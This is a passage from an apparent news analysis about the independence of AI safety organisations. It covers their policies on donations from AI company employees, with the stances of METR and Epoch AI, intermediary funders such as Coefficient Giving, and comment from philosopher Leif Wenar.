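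Selling shares does less to reduce bias, because a donor who has sold may still work at Anthropic or share its outlook. Some groups therefore refuse money from certain donors. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It said that in practice it has usually been stricter. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. Transformer found no published policy from several other groups, including FAR AI and the Center for AI Safety, on gifts from lab employees.

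A group can refuse these gifts only if it has other income. Funders such as Coefficient Giving can act as intermediaries between donors and grantees, so that an Anthropic employee cannot threaten to withdraw a particular grant. This protects individual researchers more than it protects the field from shared assumptions, especially when one funder advises many of the new donors. Coefficient Giving has asked for more funders to correct its blind spots. The philosopher Leif Wenar, a critic of effective altruism, wanted accountability for the whole AI industry because he thought companies would find competitive pressure hard to resist. But he was enthusiastic about Anthropic's staff spending their money on improving their own industry, since they understand it better than the distant problems that rich donors often take up.
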